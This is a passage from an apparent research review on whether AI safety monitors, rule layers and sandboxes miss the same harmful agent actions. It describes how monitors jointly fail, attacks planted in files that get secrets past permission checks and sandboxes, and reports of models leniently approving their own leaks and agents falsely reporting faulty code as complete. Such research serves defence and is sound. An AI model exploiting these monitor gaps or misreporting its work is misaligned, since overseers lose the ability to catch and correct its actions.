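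The evidence on shared methods is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that a shared architecture raised agreement by 7.6 points, but many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adaptations of other models, so those with the same architecture may also share data and even weights. Tieman and Markou suspect that similar data, similar methods and training on one another's outputs have left their 38 models with little diversity to exploit, but they did not test this intuition.

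Some of the overlap comes from the tests themselves. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions. But two forecasters can make the same error without sharing a flaw, for example if both sensibly give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen.

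Faulty answer keys can also inflate joint failures. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit that separates models' real errors from correct answers that the grader rejected and from faulty problems or reference solutions. As models improve, such faults can explain a larger share of their remaining failures. For Chen's mathematics result, at least ten of the 17 problems would have to be faulty to explain the whole excess over the prediction.

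Faulty answer keys are unlikely to be the main cause elsewhere. *Shared Item-Level Error* flagged 5.5% of the answers in its key as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 for answers and 0.36 for probes on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors. Kohli's key is more doubtful, because the models may apply a looser standard than people do for what counts as a contradiction. But the same nine models had an average φ of 0.44 on a different test with definite answers.

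Correlations between models from different families were about 70% to 95% as high as those within a family, so most of the correlation comes from something the companies have in common. That could be hard questions, web text that every developer uses, or both. The studies can't separate these causes because none of them trained models that differed only in their data. A developer can't remove either cause by buying a second monitor from a different supplier.

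### From test questions to an agent's actions

Across Chen's tests, the average φ ranged from 0.25 for multiple-choice science to 0.53 for mathematics. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, a φ in that range implies that both miss between 3.3% and 5.8% of them. Yang's median φ of 0.43, for monitors that judged agents' actions, falls within Chen's range. The test-question results are therefore good evidence against multiplying two monitors' miss rates to estimate how often both fail, but the range is too wide to give a value of φ for a particular product.

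Question sets also count every kind of wrong answer equally, whereas a joint miss occurs only when both monitors approve something harmful. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the models tended to answer "yes", and at their own thresholds both members of a pair accepted 30% of false claims. This fell to 13% when the researchers made the models answer "yes" only as often as the probes did. Two monitors that both lean towards approval will share many misses even if they have no particular misconception in common. A developer can reduce those misses by making the monitors stricter, but this causes more false alarms.

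Monitoring also requires judgements that exams rarely test, such as whether a user has really consented to an action. In the nearest equivalent here, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings correlated at about 0.65, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. Some of that correlation must come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

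Question sets could understate how correlated monitors' mistakes are, because a question normally contains everything needed to answer it, while a monitor receives only what the developer passes to it. If two monitors from different companies are given the same shortened record of an agent's work, both will miss any danger that the record leaves out.

They could also overstate it, because people who write tests choose questions that are hard for models. In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, φ is 0.39 when 10% of inputs are hard, but only 0.16 when 1% are. If most of the harmful actions an agent attempts are obvious, two monitors will have a lower φ on them than the same two models have on an exam.

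## Do the rules and monitors that screen an agent's actions miss the same cases?

Language models share mistakes on exam questions, but an agent's safeguards judge actions, and some of those safeguards contain no model. Yang gave the same agent actions to a rule layer and several model monitors and recorded which harmful actions each one missed. Two monitors missed the same actions far more often than they would if their failures were independent. The rule layer and a monitor missed the same actions only about as often as independence predicts, although this result is weaker on data from outside Yang's project.

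### What the layers had to judge

The test set has 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as a shell command or a request to a cloud service. Each has a label: 560 should be blocked, 379 allowed, and 180 deserve a warning. Yang counted misses on the 560 and drew the actions from three collections:

| Collection | Actions to block | Relation to the rule layer | Rule layer's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
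| Internal | 129 | Yang tuned the rules on it | 6.2% |
| Independent | 344 | The project team wrote it later and added rules where it exposed gaps | 6.1% |
| External | 87 | It covers cloud access, databases and other areas outside the rules' scope | 52.9% |

The rule layer comes from AgentTrust, a safety program that Yang also wrote. It compares the text of an action with 174 patterns. The four monitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A fifth monitor, from DeepSeek, judged the independent and external collections. Every layer could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which refers the action to a human.

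Each case came with a human-written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions for harmful actions contained a word that revealed the danger. Yang therefore hid the descriptions from the monitors. When the DeepSeek monitor could read them, it caught the five harmful actions it had missed in the external collection. The rule layer read the descriptions too, but hiding them changed only two of its 560 verdicts.

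The monitors also had no access to the user's messages, so they could not mistake a user's words for consent, as Claude Code's monitor often did. The results therefore apply to recognising dangerous actions, not to judging what a user has authorised.

### Two monitors, or a monitor and a rule layer

The clearest contrast is between two pairs that both include Opus. These figures count a referral to a human as a catch:

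| Pair | Individual miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 of 560) | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 of 560) | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Opus missed 59 harmful actions. Haiku also missed 29 of them (49%), although it missed only 10.5% of harmful actions overall. The rule layer missed seven of the 59 (12%), which is close to its usual rate.

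The other pairs show the same split, both in φ and in multiplication-equivalent layers ("equivalent layers" for short):

| | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| φ, two monitors (6 pairs) | 0.15 to 0.60, median 0.34 | 0.33 to 0.60, median 0.43 |
| φ, rule layer and monitor (4 pairs) | −0.04 to 0.04, median 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.05, median 0.01 |
| Equivalent layers, two monitors | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
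| Equivalent layers, rule layer and monitor | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

All six correlations between monitors were statistically significant, and none of the four between the rule layer and a monitor was.

Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so we can also express their overlap as a beta factor. Solving βp + ((1−β)p)² = 0.052 with p = 0.105 gives a β of about 0.46, compared with about 0.02 for nuclear plant equipment. Shared causes then account for about 4.9 percentage points of the joint miss rate, and coincidence for 0.3. As the beta factor model predicts, adding Sonnet as a third monitor of the same kind reduced the joint misses only from 29 to 26.

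Like φ, this β includes any overlap due to difficulty, so it does not measure the effect of shared training. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the same β model to an AI auditor and the agent it audits. They assume that the shared part, β, is 0.90 when the two come from the same model family, which is about twice what Yang's data give for two monitors from one developer.

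A rule layer would plausibly miss different actions from a monitor. A pattern that blocks deletions in a folder will block even a deletion that looks like routine cleanup, which a monitor might let through. But the rule layer will pass a dangerous cloud command if nobody has written a pattern for it, even though a monitor may easily identify what the command does.

### What another layer adds

Using monitors from different developers made little difference. When a referral counts as a miss, pairs of Anthropic monitors provided 1.22 to 1.32 equivalent layers, and pairs of GPT-5.5 with an Anthropic monitor provided 1.34 to 1.44. If each layer misses 10% of harmful actions, going from 1.3 to 1.4 equivalent layers lowers the joint miss rate from 5% to 4%. That gain is doubtful because the GPT-5.5 verdicts were collected earlier, in larger batches, and without a record of the exact model version.

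The DeepSeek verdicts have better records, and they show no advantage. Pairing DeepSeek with each of the other four monitors was worth 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers, with φ between 0.40 and 0.50. The lowest value was for the pair with GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company on a different continent. Pairing DeepSeek with the rule layer was worth 1.83 equivalent layers.

The difference matters more in a larger stack. The next table shows how many of the 560 harmful actions got past every layer:

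| Stack | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three Anthropic monitors | 26 | 32 |
| The same three and GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 |
| The same three and the rule layer | 4 | 4 |
| All five | 2 | 2 |

If nobody reviews the referred actions, the rule layer stops 28 of the 32 harmful actions that got past the Anthropic monitors, and GPT-5.5 stops 13. The rule layer is therefore the more useful addition to those monitors, even though it misses more harmful actions than GPT-5.5 when each works alone.

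Lowering one layer's miss rate doesn't necessarily improve the stack either. Yang added a pack of patterns for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, from 78 to 62. No stack of three monitors and the rule layer stopped any more actions as a result. Fifteen of the newly caught actions came from the external collection, and all four monitors had already caught them. If each stack's miss rate had been estimated by multiplying the miss rates of its layers, the estimate would have fallen by 20%.

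On the external collection, the pack raised φ, the correlation between the rule layer's misses and Sonnet's, from 0.18 to 0.27 when referrals counted as catches. The pack removed only misses that Sonnet did not share, so shared misses made up a larger part of the rule layer's remaining misses. The stack still let through exactly the same actions as before, but a developer who watched φ alone would conclude that it had got worse.

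By contrast, the short blocklist that missed 86% of harmful actions still stopped a few that three monitors had let through. Across the four possible groups of three monitors, the blocklist added nine catches in total, and the main rule layer added 86. These examples are few, but they show that a layer's own miss rate can be a poor guide to its value in a stack.

### How far the near-independence holds

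The rule layer's good results depend heavily on the actions being familiar. It missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in the external collection, so even if it failed independently of a monitor, it would let through about half of what the monitor missed. The published correlations imply that the four monitors missed one, four, one and three of those actions, counting referrals as catches. The rule layer stopped only two of those nine misses, fewer than independent failures would predict. The sample is tiny, but it gives a developer little reason to expect much from rules written for other kinds of action.

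Combining the collections may also make the rule layer look more independent of the monitors than it is. The rule layer did worst on the external collection, where the monitors did well, and pooling such data lowers φ. If misses were independent within each collection, we would expect the rule layer and Opus to both miss about four actions, compared with eight when we calculate from the pooled data. They both missed seven. The same calculation by collection gives about seven joint misses for Haiku and Opus, but they shared 29, so pooling does not explain the overlap between monitors.

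Yang's own test within collections points the same way. For the four pairs of the rule layer and a monitor, the odds that one layer missed a case were 1.7 to 4.0 times as high when the other had missed it, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The near-zero φ is therefore weak evidence against a modest correlation, but it does rule out one as strong as that between most pairs of monitors.

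None of these pairs passed the equivalence tests, and the ranges for their odds ratios were wide. The pooled odds ratio for the rule layer and Haiku could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.56 and 2.32. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, which missed only two of the same cases, the range was 0.31 to 10. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of pair overlap on each individual collection and are clearly separate only in the pooled data.

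Yang then tested the layers on shell commands from RedCode, another research team's benchmark. Of the 558 risky snippets that Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all judged, the rule layer missed 431 and the monitors missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means two layers' misses overlap as much as possible and 1 means they are independent, pairs of the rule layer and a monitor scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own data. Pairs of monitors scored 0.11 to 0.19 on RedCode.

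The rule layer's misses were still less correlated with the monitors' misses than the monitors' were with each other, but they were far from independent. Much of the overlap seems to come from snippet difficulty, because two of the rule layer's three pairings with monitors showed no detectable correlation once Yang compared snippets of similar difficulty. The labels may also contribute, because Yang treated every snippet as one to block and counted every warning as a miss, so the shared misses could include snippets for which a warning was reasonable.

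The causes of the overlap between monitors are also unclear. Difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on the method. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang found that disguised commands (such as encoded ones) fooled several monitors at once less often than plain commands did. Perhaps the encoding itself prompted the monitors to flag them. But at most three disguised commands got past both monitors in a pair, so the test can rule out only a strong tendency for disguise to cause joint misses.

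Another reason for caution is that Yang wrote the rule layer and all three main collections come from the same project. The external collection also leaves out 31 of its original 224 cases because a human annotator disagreed with the label that a language model had helped to assign. Excluding these cases removes labeling errors, but also the ambiguous actions on which safeguards might behave differently.

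### Does "ask a human" count as a catch?

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the other monitors and 3 for the rule layer. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was by far the most accurate monitor. If it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%, about the same as Opus.

Yang lists five conclusions that this choice reversed, although some are really changes of degree:

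| Conclusion | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4%, the best monitor | 9.8%, an ordinary one |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other monitors | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Harmful actions GPT-5.5 adds to the Anthropic monitors' catches | 21 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5's advantage over same-developer pairs | Clear | About half as large |
| Significant wins for rule-and-monitor stacks over pairs of monitors | 6 of 12 comparisons | 12 of 12 |

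The last row uses only the independent collection. On the external collection the advantage mostly disappeared, so Yang withdrew it as a general finding.

The right choice depends on how the human reviewer handles referrals. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown among ordinary prompts. If reviewers approved GPT-5.5's referrals at the same rate, about 41 of the 47 actions would go ahead, and its effective miss rate would be 8.7%. A specialist who investigates each referral could bring it much closer to 1.4%. Without a human reviewer, the result depends on whether the software rejects unanswered requests or lets them through.

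The same problem affects tests of a single monitor. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to screen commands and require approval for dangerous ones. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. By that count, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59 commands designed to evade a check. But it asked for approval in about a third of all its answers, so its result could be very different in a product where a person reads those requests.

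### When the provider changes the model

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for all 112 batches of Opus verdicts, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the model name stored with each response, which many test programs would not record.

The change was also uneven. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the external collection, 50% in the independent one and 32% in the internal one. Anyone comparing Opus's miss rates across the collections would therefore partly be comparing two models, and might mistake a difference between the models for an effect of the unfamiliar actions.

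Before collecting the data, Yang had planned to use only the Opus version that answered most often. That would have discarded half of the harmful actions, leaving 279, so Yang kept all the verdicts for the main results and reported the two versions separately as a check. The correlation between the rule layer and Opus was 0.05 for Opus 5 and −0.07 for Opus 4.8, so the main finding about this pair does not depend on combining the versions.

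Miss rates can depend heavily on the model version, however. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. Sonnet 4.6 may simply have been stricter, since it also raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5. Test conditions matter too. An earlier set of verdicts recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and only six false alarms.

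The difference between the two kinds of pair was much more stable. Yang repeated the test with a fixed version of each Anthropic model and confirmed the version on every call. With referrals counted as misses, the correlation between misses (φ) was between 0.34 and 0.58 for two monitors and between −0.05 and 0.04 for the rule layer and a monitor. A developer can therefore have some confidence that the rule layer's misses will be less correlated with a monitor's than monitors' misses are with each other, but a published miss rate may not apply to the version now running.

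### Tests that include sandboxes and typed permissions

Yang's study covers only layers that read an action before it runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed made the closest earlier measurement, on defences for chat models. A few other studies combine safeguards for agents, including sandboxes, but none reports a φ between a sandbox and another layer.

In Yang's earlier report on the rule layer, *AgentTrust* (2026), a model monitor reviewed every action that the rules had not blocked. On a collection written separately from the rules, adding the monitor lowered the miss rate from 6.4% to 0.3%, which means it caught about 95% of the harmful actions that the rules missed. It also raised the false alarm rate from 2.1% to 4.8%. The report does not give the monitor's catch rate on all harmful actions, which is needed to test whether the monitor and the rules miss cases independently.

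Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, come closest to a direct test of a permission check and a sandbox. They planted malicious instructions in material that a coding agent would read, then measured whether a secret left the machine or a protected file changed. They ran 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless tasks twice each under several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Attack runs that caused harm | Harmless runs completed |
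|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Permission check | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with approved requests sent from outside the sandbox | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox stopped every attack but also every legitimate upload, because it had no network access. To restore the uploads, Singh and Srinivasa had a program outside the sandbox send any request that the permission check approved. The check examined a request's destination but not its contents, so in four runs it approved a request that carried a secret to a permitted address, and the outside program sent it.

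The permission check alone missed six attacks: four leaks and two changes to protected files. With both safeguards in place, the sandbox stopped the two file changes but none of the leaks. This is a cascade, because an error in the permission check also opens a way around the sandbox. Multiplying the two miss rates would have predicted no harm, since the sandbox alone had a miss rate of zero. Singh and Srinivasa used one small set of tasks and one model, so the counts are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, but the arrangement that caused it is a practical way to let a sandboxed agent do useful work.

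In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tested 74 scripted attacks on coding agents, including recreations of ten publicly disclosed incidents. A list of permitted tools and commands let 66 attacks through. Adding a sandbox around the commands, modelled on those in current products, stopped only ten of these. Eight of the remaining 56 planted a file for another program, such as a code editor, to use later outside the sandbox. Commey chose attacks that exploit known gaps in these defences, so the high miss rates should not be read as rates for ordinary use. Commey never tested the sandbox without the list, so the correlation between their failures (φ) is unknown.

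Commey learned more by removing defences from a stricter system built for the study. One attack tried to replace a folder with a link to another location after the system had checked it. To prevent this, the system opened the path one folder at a time and refused links, and it also stopped programs from leaving background processes behind. The attack succeeded in all ten trials when Commey removed both protections and in none when either remained. For attacks through the version-control program Git, a filter on Git's options and a sandbox each stopped something the other missed. Removing layers one at a time and then together can show whether one layer backs up another without estimating correlation.

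With a typed permission check, the agent submits a named operation, such as "delete file", with a full path, so the check doesn't have to interpret a shell command. Jing built a check that accepts both typed requests and ordinary commands and tested it on 117 attempts to evade it. The check allowed 36, and adding a sandbox reduced that to nine. A version that accepted only typed requests allowed four of the 18 attempts that could be made in that form, but Jing did not report how that version performed with a sandbox.

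The sandbox result came from a simulation. Jing later ran 94 of the attempts against the real sandbox. Of the 66 with a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect, almost exactly the simulation's rate of 7.7%. The simulation had also predicted five successes among the 94 attempts, but none of them were the five that occurred. One reason was that the real sandbox blocked writing outside the project folder on every drive but could allow deletion on a different drive. Joint misses depend on which attempts get through, so an accurate total is not enough to estimate them.

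Evidence from payment approvals suggests that tests should also record which source each monitor reads. In the pilot experiment of *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, which covered 12 small monitors under attack, pairs that read the same source failed together more often than other pairs. Sharing a source had a rank correlation of 0.75 with failing together, compared with −0.10 for sharing a model family. Yang found no difference between developers, but all the monitors in that study read the same text, so monitors with different information might overlap less.

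## Does a model overlook more in work from its own family?

An agent and its monitor differ from two monitors judging the same action, because the agent produces the action that the monitor checks. If the agent and monitor come from the same model family, the monitor may be worst at catching the mistakes the agent tends to make.

The miss rate that matters is the monitor's rate for harmful actions the agent actually takes. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of its tasks, and its monitor misses 10% of the harmful actions in a test set. Multiplying these rates gives undetected harm in 0.1% of tasks. But if the monitor misses 40% of this agent's harmful actions, the true figure is 0.4%, and a test on actions from other sources would not reveal the difference.

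### Ignorance, familiarity and recognition

The simplest reason a model might overlook more in work from its own family is that both models lack the same knowledge. An agent that doesn't know a clean-up command also deletes backups may run it, and a monitor with the same gap will allow it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about code review and describes a coder and a reviewer from one family as "two samples from the same prior". It also concludes that their joint miss rate approaches that of either one alone, which is too strong because it would require a correlation near 1.

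A model may also prefer text that resembles what it would have written itself. Researchers measure this familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable to the model. Or the model may recognise work as its own, from the style, a label or where the work appears in the conversation, and judge it more leniently for that reason.

Each mechanism predicts that a different change will alter the verdict:

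| Mechanism | Change that should alter the verdict |
|---|---|
| Shared ignorance | Give the checker the missing fact |
| Preference for familiar output | Rewrite the same work in another style |
| Recognition of its own work | Change only who appears to be the author |

The remedies also differ. Starting a fresh conversation may stop a model from treating an action as its own, but it won't give the model knowledge it lacks. Familiarity probably matters less for agents' actions than for essays, since a short shell command has little style.

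### Judges and the models that err like them

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether model judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. They needed a measure of resemblance that corrects for accuracy, because two good models often agree simply by both being right. Their measure, CAPA, is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

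Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(k−1). Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity (CAPA) is 0.42. For two monitors that only allow or block and err equally often, CAPA equals φ.

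Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard exam questions, both as multiple choice and in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to nine judge models, which then marked the free-text answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had been more accurate on multiple choice (51% compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 with the judged model's accuracy held constant.

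Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after recruiters who favour candidates like themselves, but shared ignorance would produce the same result. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it knows, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself, whichever model wrote it. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, because it uses multiple-choice answers rather than the free-text answers that the judges marked. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they established only a correlation. Showing cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without reducing its ability, which is an unsolved problem.

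They also compared 130 models on a public leaderboard and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The objection about tempting wrong options applies here too, because CAPA also assumes that wrong answers spread evenly across the options. Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

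Even if errors are becoming more alike, joint failures need not become more common if each model also misses less. If two monitors each miss 30% of the time and their misses have a correlation (φ) of 0.2, both miss 13.2% of the time. If better models each miss 10% of the time with a φ of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of the time.

### Does a model go easy on its own work?

A judge model that prefers its own answers may be right to prefer them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier work that found such preferences mostly legitimate, because models that write better answers are also better judges. That work also found the preference harmful when the judge's own answer was wrong, which is the case that matters for a safeguard.

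Even the harmful part of self-preference may be smaller than it looks. A judge is often unsure about the questions it got wrong, and an unsure judge also misjudges other models' answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies with a control for this uncertainty, which accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found no sign that judges from three developers favoured scientific paper reviews written by models from their own family, although its test could not detect a preference that all three judges share.

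The remaining bias seems to come more from judges recognising their own work than from familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were all highly predictable to the judge. Judges still scored 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no self-preference. The programming score was 1.88 for outputs that judges recognised as their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing the stated author shifted scores even when the work was identical, which neither ignorance nor familiarity can explain.

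When a model rates an agent's action, being told who wrote it seems to matter less than where the action appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code patches and other actions. The models rated an action either in a fresh conversation, as material from a user, or in the same reply that produced it or the next one. Stating who wrote an insecure patch typically moved a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Placing the patch among the model's own replies had a much larger effect.

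In the code test, a model rating patches in a fresh conversation scored a working patch above a faulty one in 99% of random pairs. That fell to 89% when the model rated its own patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, and to 92% when it did so in the next reply. The figure stayed at 99% when the model rated another model's patches in those same formats. A developer who tested a self-monitor only on another model's code would therefore miss the drop.

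In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed planted malicious instructions if it treated the patch as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the documents itself. More reasoning did not reliably reduce this bias. A fresh conversation largely avoids it, so a separate monitor is less exposed than an agent asked whether its last command was safe.

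In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that models also preferred their own output to better human work on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. This may reflect a preference for familiar writing. But the models also struggled to identify the key findings in research tasks, and a model that can't tell which findings matter won't notice that its own report omits them.

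### The same model, a sibling or a stranger as reviewer

A fair comparison needs checkers of equal ability, which few experiments have. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest because it tests the same checker on its own solutions, on those of other models in its family and on those of models from other families. Its main comparison covers 21 models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions.

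Checkers tended to accept wrong answers more often from themselves and other models in their family than from models in other families, and the gap was larger for models that were better at solving the problems. Even between families, checkers accepted more wrong answers when the writer's solutions resembled their own. Lu and colleagues measure the practical effect as verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that were right before checking. Suppose a writer is right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. About 85% of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of about 15 points. If the checker instead accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain is only about 3.5 points.

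However, even with the same checker, some of the apparent leniency towards a model's own family could arise because that family's mistakes are harder to spot. Strong models tend to fail on hard questions, while the models from other families include small ones that make more obvious errors. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, also checked their work unprompted in 96% and 73% of their solutions, so their remaining errors had often survived a self-check already.

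Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program. Their counts separate repairs from damage:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
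| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

Claude solved 91.4% of the problems alone and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%, so Claude's better record on GPT-5.5's drafts may reflect its greater ability rather than its different training. On Claude's drafts, GPT-5.5 repaired no more than Claude did and broke four times as many. Even if GPT-5.5 overlooked more in its own work, it still repaired nearly two thirds of its own failures. Some repairs required little judgement, such as one that only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program.

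In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement could come from GPT-5.4's ability. Song also planted the errors in documents and code that Claude had written, so the result shows that different reviewers notice different errors, not that Claude overlooks errors it makes itself. The comparison is also less reliable because the records of the Claude reviews lack the raw output.

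A larger code-review experiment suggests that family is a secondary problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten current models real programming requests and used hidden tests to find work that an agent had wrongly reported as complete. Every model then reviewed 109 faulty solutions by each of the ten models, including itself, along with 109 correct solutions to the same requests. The reviewers were right only 53% of the time.

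Seven of the models, including all four from Anthropic, accepted between 77% and 95% of the faulty solutions. The three from OpenAI were stricter, but they also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Every reviewer's rejection rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for faulty code than for correct code. A reviewer that accepts 90% of the faulty code from other model families has little room to be more lenient towards its own. The agent that wrote each faulty solution had already missed the fault, so these faults were probably harder to find than most. A subtle bug is also harder to recognise than a command that deletes a database.

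### Safeguard code and its tests

The same model can write a safeguard's code, test it and review it. If the model writes a check on file edits that doesn't handle symbolic links, its tests may include a path such as `../secrets` but no link that leads out of the project folder, so the faulty check passes every test.

The evidence on models' tests comes from ordinary programs. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents submitted work once their own tests passed, although passing barely lowered the chance that the work was wrong. One reason is unrelated to family. According to *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that read faulty code before writing tests often treat its behaviour as correct. On average, only 2.98% of their tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. A model from another developer would be open to the same error if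 it worked from the same code.

Models can write useful tests in better conditions. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by models detected 69% of 29 real bugs, while the projects' existing human tests detected 17.2%. But the models had retrieved context and worked in a setting that mimics testing at the time of a fix, whereas the human tests were general-purpose. The comparison does not show that a model's tests would find faults in code it had just written.

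Models differ widely in how often they catch their own mistakes. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) asked models whether their own rewrites of old code had preserved its behaviour. The models approved 31.7% of the 262 rewrites that had not. Five models approved almost none of their faulty rewrites, while five others approved between 20% and 100%. Models that made fewer mistakes did not notice a larger share of them. One model changed the code's behaviour in 65% of its rewrites and approved none of those, while another changed it in 42% and approved them all.

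A shared lack of knowledge cannot explain every missed fault. *Broken by Default* (2026) returned 89 programs with proven security flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable, so they could usually recognise problems they had failed to avoid when writing. How much this shows depends on the rate of false alarms, since a reviewer that called every program vulnerable would score 100%. Similarly, when Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, the agents repaired a third to a half of their faulty work in one round. Starting again without that message did not help.

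Having the same model review safeguard code is therefore worthwhile, especially if it is told what kind of fault to look for. The review protects much less against a fault that neither the writer nor the developer thought to ask about.

### A stronger sibling or a weaker stranger?

Choosing a monitor from another family may mean accepting a weaker one. Imagine 1,000 harmful actions by an agent, of which 10% come from misconceptions that its whole family shares. A strong sibling misses all of those and 5% of the rest. A weaker model from another developer has none of these misconceptions but misses 20% of everything. If either checker can block an action and they otherwise err independently, the misses are:

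| Checkers | 10% from shared misconceptions | 30% from shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sibling | 145 | 335 |
| Weaker stranger | 200 | 200 |
| Two strong siblings | 102 | 302 |
| Strong sibling and weaker stranger | 29 | 67 |

The sibling is better than the stranger as the only monitor until shared misconceptions cause about 16% of the harmful actions, the share s at which s + 0.05(1−s) equals 0.20. The weaker stranger is much more useful than another sibling as a second monitor in both columns. Those figures are optimistic, because models from different families also tend to miss the same cases.

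A weaker checker can also raise more false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), two models rejected 3.8% and 9.4% of correct programs, while their weaker counterparts from the same families rejected 18.6% and 18.4%. A coding agent in the same experiments could run code and accepted none of 157 faulty programs, but it still rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. In nearly all the runs where it used commands, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only that.

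The right choice of monitor depends on how many of an agent's harmful actions come from misconceptions it shares with its family, and none of these experiments measures that share. Developers can compare candidate monitors on harmful actions their own agent has taken, but they have few such cases. With 52 cases, as in Anthropic's test of its Claude Code monitor, the sibling and the stranger in the 10% column would differ by about three misses, too few to choose between them.

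## What do tool code, permissions and sandboxes share when one team builds them?

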